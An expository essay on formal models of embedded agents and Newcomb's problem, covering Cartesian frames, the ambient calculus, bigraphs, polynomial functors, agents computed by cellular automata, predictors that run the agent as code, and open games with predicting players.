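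*Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, a forum post, argues that people disagree more about how to frame the problem's premises than about decision theory. The matrices partly support this, since little is left to argue about once the columns are settled. But the reasons for choosing the columns belong to decision theory. A causal theorist assigns the contents of the box to the columns because the choice cannot cause them. A functional theorist objects that the prediction and the choice depend on the same computation. A frame records the columns chosen but not these claims about what depends on what.

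### Seeing the box and settling its contents

In the transparent variant, the agent looks into the second box before choosing, so its contents ought to be observable. Each row now has to specify a reply to a full box and a reply to an empty one. With the contents as columns, the frame is:

| Reply if full / if empty | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box / one-box | 1000 | 0 |
| One-box / two-box | 1000 | 1 |
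| Two-box / one-box | 1001 | 0 |
| Two-box / two-box | 1001 | 1 |

This has the same form as the four-row umbrella matrix. The contents are observable, and the agent doesn't control them. No row does better in either column than always two-boxing, which causal and evidential decision theory both recommend.

An accurate predictor fills the box exactly when the agent would one-box on seeing it full. This rule leaves one column, with the entries 1000, 1000, 0 and 1 from top to bottom. The box is full in the first two rows and empty in the other two, so the agent controls the contents. By Garrabrant's theorem, it can't also observe them, even though it can see inside the box.

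The reason is that observing the contents would require an option to do what the always-two-box row does if the box is full, and what the always-one-box row does otherwise. In this frame, always two-boxing leads to an empty box and always one-boxing to a full one, so that option would make the box empty if it were full and full if it were empty. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) describes the general problem as an agent having so much control that it can falsify whatever it conditions on.

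Externalizing can make the contents observable again. If the agent's reply to a full box becomes part of the environment, the frame reduces to this:

| | Would one-box if full | Would two-box if full |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if empty | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-box if empty | 1000 | 1 |

The remaining agent can observe whether the box is full, but it no longer decides what to do with a full box, which is the decision the predictor was predicting. The theory can represent an agent that sees the contents and an agent that determines them, but only in different frames.

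### The assumption of free choice

This assumes that the agent can freely choose any element of *A*. Garrabrant and colleagues call this assumption the theory's most fundamental building block, and connect it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as something "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A deterministic program with a given input can do only one thing, so all but one of its rows describe events that cannot happen. A Cartesian frame also includes, by definition, a function from actions to outcomes, which Emmy, the agent in *Embedded Agency*, does not have.

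In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant accepts that frames share "the basic conceit of dualistic Hutter-style agents". He defends this by arguing that the division into agent and environment is only a way of looking at an embedded world, which is partly why he chose the word "frame". He wants to keep the useful parts of the dualistic picture as an approximation with known limits. The theory is meant to describe what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. Garrabrant derives inputs and outputs from the matrix instead of assuming them, and hopes this will make them depend less on exactly where the boundary is.

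This is a good answer to the charge that the theory gives every agent a soul outside the physical world, since no single frame has to be the true one. It helps less with Emmy's question of what would have happened if she had acted differently. Every option must have an outcome in every column, so the modeller has to answer that question before building the matrix.

Garrabrant doubts that the world divides into a single "true" set of variables. In a footnote, he attributes this doubt to a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can work out what its own predictor will do, but he does not argue for the view there. If he is right, Newcomb's problem may not have one correct set of columns.

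## Boundaries that move or dissolve while the system runs

Cartesian frames let a modeller redraw the boundary between agent and environment, but, like games, they don't let the environment act directly on the agent's inside. A real environment can drain a robot's battery, carry the robot from room to room or take it apart. Computer scientists who study mobile software needed to describe such events, and some of their formalisms let a system's surroundings act directly on its inside. These formalisms weren't designed to model prediction, so they show what being physically embedded requires, separately from being predicted.

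### Opening an enclosure from outside

*Mobile Ambients* (Cardelli and Gordon, 1998) introduced a calculus of "ambients", which are bounded places where computation happens. A laptop is an ambient bounded by its case and data ports, and a web page is one bounded by a file. `n[P]` stands for an ambient named *n* with the process *P* running inside it. A vertical bar between processes means that they run in parallel, and `M.P` carries out the instruction *M* and then continues as *P*. Ambients can contain other ambients, so a system forms a tree.

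Three rules change the shape of the tree:

- Enter: `n[in m.P | Q] | m[R]` becomes `m[n[P | Q] | R]`.
- Exit: `m[n[out m.P | Q] | R]` becomes `n[P | Q] | m[R]`.
- Open: `open n.P | n[Q]` becomes `P | Q`.

Under the first two rules, an instruction from inside the ambient *n* moves *n*, with everything in it, into or out of *m*. Under the third rule, a process next to *n* dissolves *n*'s boundary, and the contents keep running in the surroundings. Each instruction waits until an ambient with the right name is in the right place.

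Cardelli and Gordon had the Web in mind, but the rules also work for an embedded agent. Suppose a lab contains a robot and a process that is about to open it. The robot's program tells it to enter a van, which is parked outside the lab:

`lab[ robot[ in van.P | memory[D] ] | open robot.R ] | van[ ]`

The robot can't enter the van yet, because the van is not next to it. If the data *D* does nothing by itself, the only possible step is for the other process to open the robot:

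`lab[ in van.P | memory[D] | R ] | van[ ]`

The instruction to enter the van is now running directly inside the lab. Such an instruction moves whichever ambient surrounds it, so the whole lab goes into the van:

`van[ lab[ P | memory[D] | R ] ]`

The robot no longer exists, but its contents do. Nothing separates the rest of its program, *P*, from the process *R* that opened it. The memory still has its own boundary, but *R* can now dissolve that boundary too if *R* contains the instruction `open memory`. *R* could not do this while the memory was inside the robot.

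*On Barbs and Labels in Reactive Systems* (2010) describes such events from the point of view of the system they happen to. One rule covers a process opening an ambient in its environment, and another covers the environment opening one of the process's ambients. The second resembles a move by Opponent, except that the process loses a boundary and what was inside it mixes with whatever is outside.

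Cardelli and Gordon acknowledge that, for the contents, the environment "is being ripped open". They still consider the rule fairly well behaved, because only a process with the right capability can open an ambient, and capabilities come from the ambient's name. The name can stay secret while only selected capabilities are given out. This is a sensible way to model a firewall, but a falling rock can crush a robot without permission, so a modeller who wants to represent the rock has to give the environment the capability from the start.

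The environment can also take control of an ambient without destroying it. Cardelli and Gordon discuss a stronger kind of move, which pushes an instruction into an ambient from outside, and show how it can trap an ambient. The attacker creates an empty ambient with a secret name *k* and pushes the instruction `in k` into the victim. The victim enters *k* and can never get out, because leaving requires a capability that only someone who knows *k*'s name can provide.

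The basic calculus leaves out such moves, but an ambient can allow something similar. In Cardelli and Gordon's firewall protocol, the firewall sends out a small "pilot" ambient, which enters a visiting agent that has the password. The agent opens the pilot and then runs the pilot's last instruction, which comes from the environment and takes the agent through the firewall.

Later calculi restricted opening further. In Safe Ambients, an ambient must perform a matching action before another process can open it, and Boxed Ambients removes the open instruction altogether. These restrictions make software easier to secure but make the calculi less suitable for modelling physical damage.

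### Separating place from connection

In the basic ambient calculus, what a process can act on depends on where it is. Many real connections don't depend on location in this way. For example, a robot can leave a building and stay in radio contact with it. *The space and motion of communicating agents* (Milner, 2008) therefore represents each system as a "bigraph", which has two independent structures over the same set of nodes. The place graph records which nodes are inside which others, and the link graph records which nodes are connected, wherever they are.

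In one of Milner's examples, people in two buildings hold a conference call. One rule lets a person enter a room, which changes her place but not her links. Another lets her leave the call without moving. *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025) applies such rules to maps of real places. One of its rules takes an agent out of a building but keeps the agent linked to its identifier. Because the modeller writes the rules, bigraphs can also reproduce other calculi. *A CSP implementation of the bigraph embedding problem* (2014), for example, writes the rule for opening an ambient as a bigraph rule.

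Part of a system can also be a bigraph, with an interface that specifies where the rest of the world may attach. *Introducing The Maximum Common Bigraph Problem* (2026) describes the places in an interface as standing for unknown or empty structure above and below the part. When a modeller fits the part into a larger bigraph, the two join at every place and link in their common interface, and Milner writes that the interface then "ceases to exist". The boundary is therefore part of an incomplete description of the world and need not appear in the complete one. In this respect, a bigraph is closer to Emmy's situation in *Embedded Agency* than a game is.

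Bigraph rules can copy things as well as move them. Milner considers a rule that replaces a node with two copies of its contents. Suppose the contents are a robot whose controller and arm share a private link. After copying, both controllers and both arms are on the same link, so the two robots can interfere with each other. Milner has to extend the basic theory to give each copy its own private link.

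The basic rules also don't record which node after a step corresponds to which node before it. A system's history can show that someone entered a room, but not that the same person entered three rooms in a row. Milner suggests adding a way to track identity. If an agent's surroundings can copy it, a model would need such tracking to express which of the resulting agents, if any, is the original.

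### Interfaces that depend on the state

Polynomial functors describe a different kind of change, where what can cross the boundary varies from moment to moment. A polynomial lists a system's possible "positions" and gives each one a set of "directions". On the usual reading, a position is an output, and its directions are the inputs the system can receive next.

A robot with three positions might accept three commands while it is working, only a charger when its battery is flat, and nothing once it is wrecked. Its interface is the polynomial *y*³ + *y* + 1, in which each term is a position and each exponent is the number of possible inputs. The wrecked position is the term 1 because *y*⁰ = 1. To describe the robot's behaviour, the modeller adds a set of internal states and assigns each state a position, plus a next state for each input that position allows, so a wrecked robot has no next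 state.

Hutter's agent has the same set of possible perceptions in every cycle. In this notation, such an interface has the form *My*ᴺ, with *M* possible outputs and the same *N* possible inputs after each output. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (2026) calls this special case a monomial.

A map from one polynomial to another sends positions forward and directions back. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains this as one program calling another, where a position is the argument of a call and a direction is an answer to it. The first program receives an argument, uses it to compute an argument for the second program, and converts the second program's answer into its own. Each such map makes exactly one call, so in Newcomb's problem it has the same limitation as a game that can be opened only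 once.

A polynomial lists every position and direction in advance, so an interface can change only in ways the model already allows, much as a game has a fixed set of legal plays. The robot can end up wrecked only if its own table of next states includes that result for some input, so the modeller has to anticipate every kind of damage. In the ambient calculus, by contrast, the rule for opening an ambient works whatever program is inside.

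Several 2026 papers apply this kind of mathematics to AI agents. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, uses polynomials to describe both agents built on large language models and gene regulatory networks in cells. An agent that has just requested a web search, for example, would have a position whose possible inputs are search results. Banu claims only that the two kinds of system have comparable interfaces, not that they work by the same mechanisms. The paper's typing rules exclude certain faulty connections between agents, and it proves bounds on how far redundant checks can suppress errors, allowing for errors that tend to occur together. Whether agents still perform well once connected has to be tested, and Banu reports mostly no interference between components, with one negative case. Agents can gain new tools while running, but only through a registry that checks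 their permissions.

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) separates the phase in which a language model plans a workflow from the phase in which agents carry it out. It breaks the model down into basic operations with a partial order of execution, and uses polynomial functors in describing how both phases unfold.

de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, use a different tool, hypergraph categories, to compare whole agent designs, including Hutter's AIXI. They distinguish how an agent's modules are connected from how its knowledge is organised. One of their illustrations is a doctor who always observes, decides, treats and evaluates in that order, while her understanding of diseases grows more detailed.

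These papers provide a common notation for agents, and Banu's also gives some guarantees about connecting them. The changes they describe, such as a new tool or a better understanding of a disease, pass through channels built into the design, but an environment can break into an agent without such a channel.

### An agent computed by its world

Programmers use many languages through a read-eval-print loop, which reads a command, evaluates it, prints the result and repeats. An agent can have the same type as this loop. Its "print" function turns its internal state into an action, and its "eval" function combines that state with an incoming signal to produce a new state. The environment also has print and eval functions, which use the state of the world instead of the agent's internal state. Each side's output is the other's input, so the description is symmetric, as it is for Player and Opponent.

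The objection to this type is that it ignores how long computation takes. The eval function can be any function, and the world advances by only one step however long that function would take to compute. Hutter's environment likewise does not advance while the agent computes. A modeller could limit the computation allowed in each round, but would have to choose the limit by hand.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive a limit from the embedding itself. They start with an environment without an agent. Its state is a pattern of symbols over infinitely many cells, of which only finitely many are non-blank. Every cell follows the same rule, which computes its next value from the current values of that cell and a finite set of others. The environment must also be able to simulate any algorithm.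 Conway's Game of Life meets these conditions. It runs on an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent by choosing a finite set of cells for its internal state, and other finite sets for its inputs and outputs. One function maps the input and internal state to the output, and another gives the next internal state. The environment's own dynamics carry out both functions, so all of the agent's computation is part of the environment's.

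The agent's boundary consists of the outside cells needed to work out what its internal cells will do next. It grows with the number of steps considered, because influences can travel one cell per step from any direction. For a single cell in the Game of Life, the boundary contains 8 cells for one step, 24 for two, and 440 for ten. An agent that takes ten steps to compute a reply is therefore exposed to more of the world than one that replies after a single step, since the world keeps changing while it computes.

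Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary for some number of steps coincides with the input cells, the embedded agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent with memory in a partly observable environment. This recovers the usual division between agent and environment in a world that did not start with one. But the inputs include everything that can affect the agent's inside. In the Game of Life, a moving pattern that crashes into the agent's memory and scrambles it counts as an input, whereas in Hutter's model the environment can't alter the agent's work tape.

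A second result is that the size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are impossible for it. For example, an agent with ten black-or-white internal cells has 1024 possible states. While its input stays the same, it can't output "white" 1024 times and then "black", because after 1024 steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and all of those output "white". Adding cells raises the limit, but every agent is finite, unlike the environment. Orseau and Ring's agent was also computed by its environment, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind did not study learning with limited capacity.

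The experiments are about learning more than embedding. They trained neural networks to behave in ways that become predictable only if the network keeps learning. Networks with purely linear layers sustained this behavior, and deeper ones did better, while networks with a standard nonlinearity failed to sustain it. The networks observed only their own actions and had no external environment, so the experiments don't test what happens when an agent's surroundings interfere with it.

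The definition also ties an agent to a fixed set of cells. This works for a stationary machine, but a glider in the Game of Life moves diagonally across the grid and leaves its original cells behind. Following it would require redrawing the boundary as it moves. An ambient's boundary moves with it automatically because its name and contents move together.

### Twins without a shared choice

These models can represent an agent being moved, enlarged or destroyed, but they don't specify what an agent should choose, or make anything depend on what it would choose. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows this limitation. None of the papers models it, but a version is easy to write in the ambient calculus, with two copies of `twin[ in cooperate | in defect ]` next to two empty ambients, `cooperate[ ]` and `defect[ ]`. Each twin can enter either ambient, and its other instruction then has to wait because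 the other ambient is no longer next to it. All four outcomes are possible, including the two in which the twins choose differently, because the calculus resolves each copy's options separately.

Removing `in defect` from the shared program makes both twins cooperate, but it also removes the option to defect. The Game of Life has a similar problem. Two copies of an agent with the same starting state and the same inputs always act alike, but each starting pattern has only one future. To ask what would have happened if a twin had defected, the modeller has to change the pattern and decide whether to change one twin or both.

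A model of Newcomb's problem also needs a way for the predictor to work out what the agent will choose. In the ambient calculus, a predictor can open the agent, carry it away or trap it, but no rule lets the predictor read the agent's program or copy an agent that is already running. The modeller would have to put a second copy inside the predictor from the start. A bigraph rule could make that copy during the run, but another rule would have to run the copy and fill the box according to its choice.

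## Predictors that run the agent

In the ambient calculus, a modeller has to build a second copy of the agent before a predictor can run it. Most programming languages make this much easier, because a program can call the same procedure more than once. The environment can therefore contain a very simple predictor that calls the agent once to decide whether to fill the box and again to let the agent choose.

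### Newcomb's problem in five lines

A forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes the world as a program that calls the agent and returns the resulting payoff. In thousands of dollars, its version of Newcomb's problem amounts to this:

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    box = 1000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    return box if choice == "one" else box + 1
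```

In game semantics, this program is a strategy on !Choice ⊸ ℕ. Against an agent that always takes one box, the run goes as follows:

1. Opponent asks the world for the payoff.
2. The world asks the agent for a decision.
3. The agent answers "one".
4. The world asks the agent for a decision again.
5. The agent answers "one".
6. The world answers 1000.

Steps 2 to 5 are hidden moves between the world and the agent, so an outside observer sees only the opening question and the number 1000. The questions in steps 2 and 4 are identical, and the one in step 2 counts as a prediction only because of what the world does with the answer.

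Hutter's environment could also contain a copy of the agent, but comparing policies meant changing the agent and leaving the copy as it was. In the interaction game, the prediction and the choice both come from calls to whichever agent the modeller connects to the world, so replacing the agent changes both. The contents of the box depend causally on the prediction, but the prediction and the choice depend on each other only logically, because the same program computes them.

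Step 4 is legal only because the "!" allows repeated calls. Abramsky explains that when one single-use strategy is applied to another, the interaction changes the state of both, with "no way of returning to the original state", so a single-use agent that has answered the predictor cannot choose again.

The "!" therefore stands for the physical assumption that something can copy the agent or restore it to an earlier state. Neal points out that this is easy if the agent is a program on a digital computer. The predictor can duplicate the program and run the duplicate on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings. It may be impossible if the agent is a person. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy because copying a state disturbs it, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would reliably make the same choice.

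### Which agents the predictor gets right

The payoff depends on the agent's two answers:

| Agent | First call | Second call | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | one | one | 1000 |
| Always two-boxes | both | both | 1 |
| Has a memory cell | one | both | 1001 |
| Has a memory cell, opposite rule | both | one | 0 |

The third agent's memory cell starts at 0. At each call the agent reads the cell and then sets it to 1. It answers "one" if it read 0 and "both" if it read 1, so it gets the million and the thousand.

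The predictor's code is the same in every row, but it is always right about the first two agents and always wrong about the others. The first two are deterministic and innocent, which leaves them only three strategies here: always answer "one", always answer "both", or never answer. None of these can make the prediction wrong. The agents with a memory cell aren't innocent, so they aren't limited to these strategies.

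In a Cartesian frame, the modeller had to delete the rows in which the predictor was wrong. Excluding agents with memory has the same effect. The modeller still has to impose this condition, but it is easier to justify because it is about how the agent works rather than about boxes or predictions.

The predictor has to ask its question in the right circumstances. Even an innocent agent can answer "one" before noon and "both" afterwards if it can read a clock, so Neal's predictor has to simulate the room as well as the person in it. A predictor could also get around the memory cell if it could reset the cell to 0 between calls, but Opponent has no move that rewrites Player's memory.

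Prediction can also fail because the agent randomises. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability *p* and makes a fresh random draw at each call. The first answer is worth 1000*p* on average and the second adds 1 − *p*, so the average payoff is 1000*p* + (1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* = 1, so randomising doesn't help, as with twins that toss independent coins. The prediction is correct with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is only one half for a fair coin. People may be partly like this agent. Neal suggests that someone's choice could depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks while they are working out what to do.

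If both calls used the same random draw, the prediction would always be correct, and the agent would get 1000 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. The average payoff wouldn't change, because the payoff is the sum of two amounts, one set by each answer, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. An agent's average winnings therefore can't show whether the predictor was accurate.

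In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguish between learning what a randomising agent will actually do and learning only its probabilities. If a robot plays rock-paper-scissors at random, an opponent who learns each move in advance can win every time, while one who learns only that the three moves are equally likely gains no advantage. If an agent randomises afresh each time it is run, a predictor that runs it once learns neither its actual move nor its probabilities, and gets only one sample of its behaviour.

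A predictor that knew the probabilities could use them directly, for example by filling the box whenever *p* is at least one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin would then average 1000.5, more than any deterministic agent without memory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that a predictor is equivalent to one that samples the agent at most *N* times exactly when its probabilities of filling the box and of leaving it empty are both polynomials in *p* and 1 − *p*, of degree at most *N* and without negative coefficients. A rule that jumps at one half isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of calls can reproduce it, although a majority vote over many calls comes close.

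### Choosing for one call or for every call

An agent that can tell the calls apart should answer "one" when the world is predicting and "both" when the choice is real, as the agent with the memory cell does. The same ability can prevent cooperation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two programs that watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma before playing it for real. The simulated programs have nothing to watch, so the real ones know that they are real, and the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection.

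An innocent agent cannot tell which call it is in. It could regard itself as choosing only its current answer, with the answer to the other call fixed, or as choosing the answer to every call at once.

Causal decision theory supports choosing for one call only. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states the underlying assumption that changing an action at one point doesn't cause a change at any other, even if the player can't tell the two points apart. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) applies the same idea to a driver who passes two motorway exits and can't remember whether she is at the first or the second. She controls what she does at this exit but not at the next.

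Neal works out the consequences for Newcomb's problem. In thousands of dollars, the real participant's payoffs are:

| This call | Real choice, predicted "one" | Real choice, predicted "both" | Prediction, real choice "one" | Prediction, real choice "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1001 |
| Both | 1001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Answering "one" lowers the payoff by 1 if this call is the real choice and raises it by 1000 if this call is the prediction. If each has a probability of one half, one-boxing is better by 499.5 on average, as Cooper and colleagues also calculate. Neal therefore thinks causal decision theory recommends one-boxing here, as he argued earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

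One-boxing is better whenever the agent's chance of being in the prediction exceeds 1 in 1001, so the exact probability hardly matters. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin, runs the agent on tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box on heads, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of a quarter or a third to being in the prediction, but both are far above the threshold.

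The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. If an agent cared only about its own future, its choice would matter to it only if it were real, since a simulated agent's future presumably ends with the simulation. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre that a being whose thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's would not care about the participant's money. Whether a program would care depends on the goal its programmer gave it.

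People have the same reason to one-box if Neal is right that predicting them reliably requires simulating them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting your choice a "you-complete" problem because it would require such a simulation.

A comment on the forum post suggests choosing for every call instead, by replacing each call to the agent with the same constant, running the world, and picking the constant that gives the highest payoff. One-boxing then gives 1000 and two-boxing gives 1, a difference of 999. Choosing for one call gives half that difference, 499.5, which Neal explains is the benefit of changing one of two answers.

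The two approaches agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma. The five-line program also computes one twin's payoff in that dilemma, if "one" means cooperating and the first call is the other twin's move. Suppose each call's output is chosen to maximize the payoff of the twin making that move. Two agents that each choose for one call then both defect, as causal decision theory usually recommends against a twin, while a single agent that chooses for both calls cooperates. Cooper and colleagues avoid mutual defection by letting a player believe that she may be a simulation inside her twin's decision, acting for her real self.

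Even calls with the same goal can get stuck in a poor outcome. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every call one-boxes with probability *p*, the majority does so with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The average payoff is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, at eight cents more than the million dollars from always one-boxing. A little randomness is worth the risk because a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority.

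An agent that chooses for one call can reach the same result. It is the real participant with probability one quarter, in which case one-boxing costs 1. Otherwise it is a simulation, and its choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected advantage of one-boxing is ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1000 − ¼. This is zero at Neal's best value of *p*, so the agent has no reason to change its choice.

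But the formula also gives −¼ when *p* is 0. If an agent expects all its other calls to take both boxes, changing one answer can't change the majority, so it takes both boxes too and ends up with 1. Cooper and colleagues restate a general theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein that the best overall policy is always stable in this sense if every call goes to an exact copy of the agent and the agent has suitable beliefs about which call it is in. This example shows that much worse policies can also be stable.

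This is a good reason to choose for every call. Another is that choosing for one call can involve comparing options that no available strategy could produce. For example, a memoryless one-boxer that considers changing only its real choice imagines a payoff of 1001, which only an agent with memory can reliably get. A third reason comes from viewing an agent as a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose. On this view, advice is bad for the agent if it leads some of the agent's decisions to defeat that purpose, even if each decision is the best response to the others.

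Neal replies that the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice. This is a good objection to replacing every call with a constant, but not to choosing one *rule* for every call, which is how Neal finds the best value of *p*.

The remaining objection is that choosing for every call means treating answers as under the agent's control even when the current call doesn't cause them. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent reasoning about simulations influences either the prediction or the real choice, while theories such as functional decision theory let it influence both at once. A programmer who writes the agent's code does determine every answer, but it is less clear that the agent can take the programmer's point of view within a single call.

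### A full box that may be imaginary

In the transparent variant, the agent has one reply for a full box and another for an empty one, so the world is a strategy on !(Choice & Choice) ⊸ ℕ. The world first queries the agent's reply to a full box and fills the box if that reply is "one". It then queries the agent's real choice, showing the agent what the box contains. Deterministic, innocent agents get the same payoffs as against a perfect predictor.

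The first call, which is the prediction, shows the agent a full box before the world has filled anything, so an agent that sees a full box can't be sure it contains money. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one sees it only in the prediction, while an agent that would take one box sees a full box in both calls. In either case, the chance of being in the prediction is far above 1 in 1001, so even a causal reasoner should one-box on seeing a full box. It should take both boxes on seeing an empty one, which appears only in the real choice.

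### When the agent runs the predictor

So far, only the predictor has run the agent. If the agent can also run the predictor, it might try to find out what is in the box before choosing:

```
def predictor():
    return agent()

def agent():
    return predictor()
```

The predictor calls the agent, which calls the predictor, and so on without end. The box is therefore never filled, and the world never returns a payoff.

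This agent is written to do whatever the predictor predicts, so either prediction would be correct. If an agent called the predictor and did the opposite, neither prediction would be correct. Running the programs can't distinguish these cases, because in both the agent and predictor call each other endlessly.

Both programs are deterministic and innocent, and each one's next move is always to ask the other a question. The conditions that make an agent predictable therefore don't guarantee that the prediction finishes. Abramsky's rules for winning infinite plays prevent endless exchanges when one strategy supplies another's input, but his theorem doesn't cover a loop in which each supplies the other's. Kovarik and colleagues describe the same regress between programs that simulate each other. The regress ends if each program has a small chance of answering without running a simulation.

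## Predictors as feedback loops: open games

When an agent and its predictor call each other, the move and the prediction depend on each other, forming a feedback loop. *The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) gives such loops an exact meaning. It combines game semantics with game theory, the study of players who pursue their own payoffs, so it also provides a test of whether a player has chosen well.

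### A game in four steps

Hedges builds on open games, which Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, introduced as parts from which to assemble larger games. An open game is an exchange between a system and its environment:

1. The environment gives the system a state *x*.
2. The system makes a move *y*.
3. The environment returns a payoff *r*.
4. The system passes a payoff *s* back to the environment.

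In an example from Ghani and colleagues, you receive a bonus and give some money to a friend who knows about champagne, asking him to buy you a bottle. For the friend, *x* is the money and what he knows about your bonus, *y* is what he does in the shop, *r* is the bottle he gets there, and *s* is the bottle he hands to you. What you get for your move therefore depends on his last step. Open games connect this way, with step 4 of one game supplying step 3 of another. A payoff can be an object, such as the bottle here, instead of a number.

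Two functions describe the system's behaviour. One computes *y* from *x*, and the other computes *s* from *x* and *r*. Functional programmers call such a pair a lens and use it to read and update parts of data structures. The definition builds in the order of events, because the function that computes *y* does not take *r* as an input.

Several players may control the system together, each pursuing their own payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and each profile determines a lens. A part of the world that makes no choices, such as a rule for paying out money, is an open game with no players and only one profile.

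The environment's strategy, called a context, also has two parts. The history *h* is the state that the environment supplies in step 1. The continuation *k* is a function that gives a payoff for every move the system could make. To complete the definition of an open game, the modeller specifies which profiles win in which contexts. In Hedges's version, the system wins if its profile is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The environment tries to prevent this. The system always wins a game without players, since there is no one who could gain by changing strategy.

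### Comparing a move with its alternatives

The simplest open game with a player is a single decision. The player's strategy σ assigns a move to each possible state, so in the context (*h*, *k*) the player makes the move σ(*h*). The player wins if this move maximises *k* over the available moves. *Bayesian open games* (2019) describes players as lenses that "care about the feedback they receive from the environment".

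This rule depends on the payoffs of moves the agent didn't make, which the context includes. Suppose an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and receives 1 (in thousands of dollars, as before). If the predictor would have filled the opaque box for a one-boxer, *k*(one) is 1000 and the agent has lost. If the box was going to be empty whatever the agent did, *k*(one) is 0 and the agent has won. The moves and the payoff received are the same in both cases, so Japaridze's computability logic, where the score depends only on the run, has to score them the same.

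The modeller has to supply those payoffs. Hedges does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but his rule gives these results for three possible contexts:

| Opaque box | *k*(one) | *k*(both) | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, whatever the agent does | 1000 | 1001 | both |
| Empty, whatever the agent does | 0 | 1 | both |
| Full only if the agent takes one box | 1000 | 1 | one |

The first two contexts are the columns of the larger Cartesian frame for Newcomb's problem, and the third is the only column of the smaller one. The modeller has to choose between the contexts first, as with the frames.

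### Why an observation can't depend on a later move

The third context has the right payoffs, but it doesn't specify when the predictor fills the box. Representing a prediction made before the move would require the state *x* in step 1 to depend on the move *y* in step 2. A context can't express this dependence because only its continuation is a function of the move. Its history is a single state, which the environment chooses before the system does anything.

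Connecting several open games doesn't help either. Ghani and colleagues draw them as boxes joined by wires, with observations and moves flowing forwards and payoffs flowing backwards. A component called a counit sends a forward-flowing value back, so that a payoff reaches the player whose move produced it. Ghani and colleagues call the backward values "teleological" because they are future values that players reason about. A player can consider what payoff each move would lead to, but doesn't receive the payoff before moving.

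A predictor wired to the agent's move would need the opposite component, a unit, which turns a later value into an earlier observation. In step 2, the unit would have to output the value it receives in step 3. But its output can't depend on anything it receives later, so it can only output a constant. Open games therefore have no units.

*The algebra of predicting agents* (Bolt, Hedges and Winschel, 2018) replaces the missing component with a player that outputs a guess, later receives the true value, and wins if the two are equal. Its guess is therefore right in every equilibrium. If two such players try to predict each other, any value on which they agree is an equilibrium, just as two people who want to meet in New York are happy with any place as long as both go there.

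We can use this player as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. It guesses what the agent will do and fills the opaque box accordingly. The agent then chooses without seeing the guess. To check whether the agent could do better, we change the agent's strategy and hold the predictor's fixed, which also fixes the guess. Taking both boxes then gives the agent 1 more, whatever the guess. In the only equilibrium, the agent takes both boxes, the predictor expects this, and the agent receives 1. The predictor is always right in equilibrium, but the agent still behaves as causal decision theory recommends.

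With a plain wire from the move to the box, as in the third context, the agent takes one box. Bolt and colleagues explain that, in general, a wire with a predicting player inserted in it carries the same values as a plain wire in every equilibrium. The two differ when another player considers a different move, because a plain wire would transmit the new move while the predicting player would keep its guess.

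Bolt and colleagues also tried treating games as equivalent if they behave alike in equilibrium, but found that replacing part of a larger game with an equivalent part can change how the whole game behaves. In Newcomb's problem, for example, replacing the plain wire with the predicting player changes the agent's choice from one box to two. What an agent should do therefore depends on how the prediction would respond if the agent chose differently, as well as on the predictor's record of success.

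### Adding feedback

In the second half of his paper, Hedges allows wires to bend in both directions. He uses the Int construction, a standard way to build two-way processes from one-way processes with feedback. The system now computes both *y* and *s* from *x* and *r*. A lens is the special case in which *y* doesn't depend on *r*.

The context also changes, with both *h* and *k* becoming functions of the system's outputs, *y* and *s*. In a single decision, *s* carries no information, so *h* is a function from moves to observations. Hedges points out that "the future action may affect the past observation".

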